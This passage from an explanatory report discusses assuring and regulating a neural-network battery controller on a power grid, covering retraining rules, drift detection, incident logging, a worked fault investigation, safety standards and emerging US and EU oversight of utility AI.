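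The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, offers another approach. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. The battery's reviewer could likewise approve a retraining procedure in advance, with a fixed network size, a maximum difference from the previous version, and a list of proofs and tests to repeat. A version that meets all of these conditions could go through a shorter shadow stage, while any other version would need a full review.

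| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained or compressed weights | Direction and sensitivity proofs, simulation with new test cases, intervention rate, shadow running |
| New flow meter or communication link | Delay and error measurements, hardware tests, and the line-limit proof if the assumptions have changed |
| New line, power plant or RAS setting nearby | Operating domain, line-limit proof, simulation with other equipment |
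| More batteries with the same network | The whole case, starting with the line-limit proof, shared failures and combined changes in power |
| Changed cap or monitor | Every argument that relies on it, and its response to deliberately bad commands |

The line-limit proof is missing from the first row because it relies on the cap and not on the weights.

Frequent retraining can also cause legal problems. The grid's cybersecurity standards include change management requirements, and Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) warns that owners who update models often may find these hard to meet. Fewer, larger updates would make compliance easier but would leave known faults in service for longer.

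Leniency about threshold changes could leave a gap in review if software starts to choose the thresholds. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which the regulator NERC submitted to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, suggested that AI could make protection settings adaptive, so people would not have to change them. The comments were mainly about benefits, and NERC called its view of grid uses preliminary. If an owner added such software to an RAS, the installation would count as new logic and need a review. But each later threshold change might look like an ordinary setting change, and the software could make thousands of them. The reviewer should therefore approve the range within which the software may move each threshold, and how fast it may do so.

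### Drift in the grid and in the data

A case can also become invalid without any change to the controller, because the conditions around it change. Engineers call this drift when the change is gradual. Suppose a new transmission line changes how power divides across the grid, and each megawatt from the battery now adds 0.6 MW to the neighbouring line instead of 0.5. At its 20 MW cap, the battery adds 12 MW to an idle flow of 490 MW, so the line carries 502 MW. The controller's network, the cap and the proof's arithmetic are unchanged, but the proof's assumption of 0.5 MW is now false.

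The owner can check for this directly by measuring how the line flow responds to the battery. A 20 MW step in the battery's power should change the flow by 10 MW, but after the change it shifts the flow by 12 MW. Other grid users can hide the 2 MW difference in a single step, but it shows up in the average of a few hundred. These should be scheduled test steps, because the learned controller's ordinary moves respond to the line flow and would bias the average.

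The readings can drift as well. For example, prices may now reach €400 when they never exceeded €150 in training. A simple alarm on each input catches this case but misses unusual combinations, such as a high price with a low voltage when each is within its normal range. The software can also measure how far each new set of readings is from the nearest one in the training data. The auditor can use large distances to decide where to test next, though a large distance doesn't mean that the command is wrong.

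Falling income is a poor warning of drift, because the battery could earn more than ever while its controller relies on an assumption about the line that is no longer true.

### Records that can reconstruct an event

After an incident, an investigator needs to be able to run the network again on exactly the same inputs. For each command, the log should therefore contain:

- The raw readings, with the time of each measurement and the time it arrived.
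- The readings after pre-processing.
- The fingerprint of the network file.
- The network's output, and the command after each piece of fixed code.
- The power that the battery actually delivered.

At one 200-byte record a second, the battery would produce about 6.3 GB a year, so storage is not a good reason to keep less. That rate is too slow to show what happens during a grid fault, so a separate recorder should capture voltages and currents at high speed for a few seconds before and after each disturbance. The clocks also have to agree, because if the battery's clock is two seconds off, nobody can tell whether the battery reduced its power before or after the RAS tripped a generator.

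Every month, the owner should replay an ordinary day from the log through the archived network to find any gaps before an accident. If the network does not reproduce the recorded commands, something is missing from the log.

NERC requires owners of remedial action schemes to keep most compliance evidence dating back to their last audit, and to keep it longer if an investigation is under way. The EU AI Act generally requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short to compare one winter with the next.

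### Investigating when there is no rule to blame

After each operation of an RAS, NERC asks, among other things, whether the scheme responded as designed. Nobody designed the battery's individual commands, so the investigator has to check instead whether the battery stayed within its requirements, and then describe its behaviour precisely enough for somebody to correct it.

Suppose the battery spends an afternoon swinging between 5 and 60 MW of discharge every few seconds. The line is well below its limit, so the cap never acts. The investigation could go like this:

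1. An engineer replays the log through the archived network and gets the same commands, so a corrupted file or a hardware fault is unlikely.
2. The engineer changes one reading at a time. Only the voltage matters much. At 98% of its nominal value the network commands 5 MW, and at 97% it commands 60 MW.
3. A search over nearby conditions shows that this jump occurs whenever the price is below €45.
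4. A simulation with the grid included reproduces the swings. Discharging raises the local voltage, the network then cuts its command, and the voltage falls again.
5. The training records show that the simulator held the voltage constant, so the network never learned that its commands affect it.

The investigator knows when the fault occurs, how the grid sustains it and why training allowed it. That is enough for a corrective plan, even though nobody has found a rule inside the network or explained why its weights produce this jump. The owner can use fixed code to limit the response to voltage now and retrain in a better simulator later. If the swings persist in simulation after these changes, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

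The battery met all four of its requirements that afternoon, so the investigators should also add a limit on sensitivity to voltage. The owner should check other batteries that run the same network.

The absence of a rule probably won't protect the owner from penalties. Mondaq describes it as an open question whether a company faces the same enforcement when an AI's decision breaks a reliability standard as when a human's does. But it says that even unintentional violations can carry substantial penalties, and that NERC considers whether the company reported the violation itself, cooperated with the investigation and had a compliance programme.

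### What standards and regulators accept

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment such as shutdown systems working correctly. For a function that operates continuously, even the lowest of its four safety integrity levels requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years. The standard also prescribes development methods, and its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at the upper three levels. That entry covers only this one technique, though people sometimes read it as a ban on all AI. The larger obstacle to approving a learned controller is that many of the prescribed methods assume a readable design.

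ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI in functional safety, TR 5469, in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

| Class | Can existing safety standards cover it? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes |
| II | Not fully, but developers can identify extra measures that make up the difference |
| III | No, and nobody has identified sufficient measures |

The report separately considers how a system uses the AI. A network that carries out a safety function needs far more evidence than one separated from that function by a reliable barrier. This is a reason to put the battery's line limit in fixed code. As a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements, so an owner can't claim to comply with it. ISO and IEC began drafting a technical specification, TS 22440, to provide requirements.

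Aviation regulators have been more specific. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out what it would expect of machine learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It left more autonomous systems, and reinforcement learning, for later. In November 2025 EASA put its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI out for consultation. Developers can use the proposal to decide what evidence to prepare, but they can't yet rely on it for approval.

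In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. The regulators advise considering both the consequences of a failure and how autonomous the AI is. The principles do not create licensing requirements, so an applicant still has to satisfy each country's existing rules.

The EU AI Act, which is binding law, classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk AI must manage risks, control the quality of their training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and allow for human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

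Whether the battery's network would count as a safety component is debatable. The Act, as adopted, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. If a sound cap prevents the network from overloading the line, the owner can argue that a network failure would not endanger either. The legal classification then depends on much the same evidence as the assurance case. Even if the network counts, the Act generally lets providers in this category assess their own compliance, so the owner would still have to arrange an independent reviewer.

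### New York's inquiry

US state regulators are still finding out where utilities use AI. As of August 2026, according to Mondaq, no state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations. Only Arizona had opened a formal examination, with questions about forecasting, procurement and planning.

New York followed on 17 September. Its regulators have so far only ordered the information they need for an audit, although Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, calls the inquiry itself an audit. The state's electric, gas and water utilities have 60 days to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, along with their policies and procedures, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The first filings are due in mid-November, so there are no findings yet. Utilities will then file twice a year, and the commission will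 use the information to decide what regulations it needs, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

Most known uses are far from direct control. Utilities predict outages and electricity use, and the New York Power Authority analyses drone data to manage vegetation near its lines. The order's definition of AI is much broader, covering any machine-based system whose decisions influence real environments. The hypothetical battery would fit that definition, but it might not appear in any utility's inventory if an independent trading company owned it.

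The commission plans to compare the utilities' procedures with "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". The comparison could reveal, for example, that a company has no policy for retraining. It would not show whether a particular controller keeps a line below its limit, because checking that requires the network, its requirements and the test results.

In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's regulator for a similar review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that they want details of each system, its level of human oversight and any outside suppliers.

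### EPRI's SAFERai.power

A common format for evidence would help both owners and regulators. EPRI (2026) launched SAFERai.power on 6 August, promising a risk framework, an open-source assessment tool and the evidence templates mentioned earlier. The framework is to include failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails. EPRI describes the project as an extension of existing frameworks, not a new general model for governing AI.

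The templates could be the most useful part for an auditor, because suppliers often hold the training records that the owner lacks. The templates would need to require specific results, such as the number of "unknown" answers from a verifier or the longest measured delay, because a supplier's statement that it has tested the system would add little on its own.

The founding members include Con Edison, the New York Power Authority, and technology companies such as Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to T&D World. Their engineers know how these systems work, but some members also sell AI or want to deploy it, so it matters who decides how much evidence is enough. No finished framework, template or tool appears to be public as of mid-October 2026.
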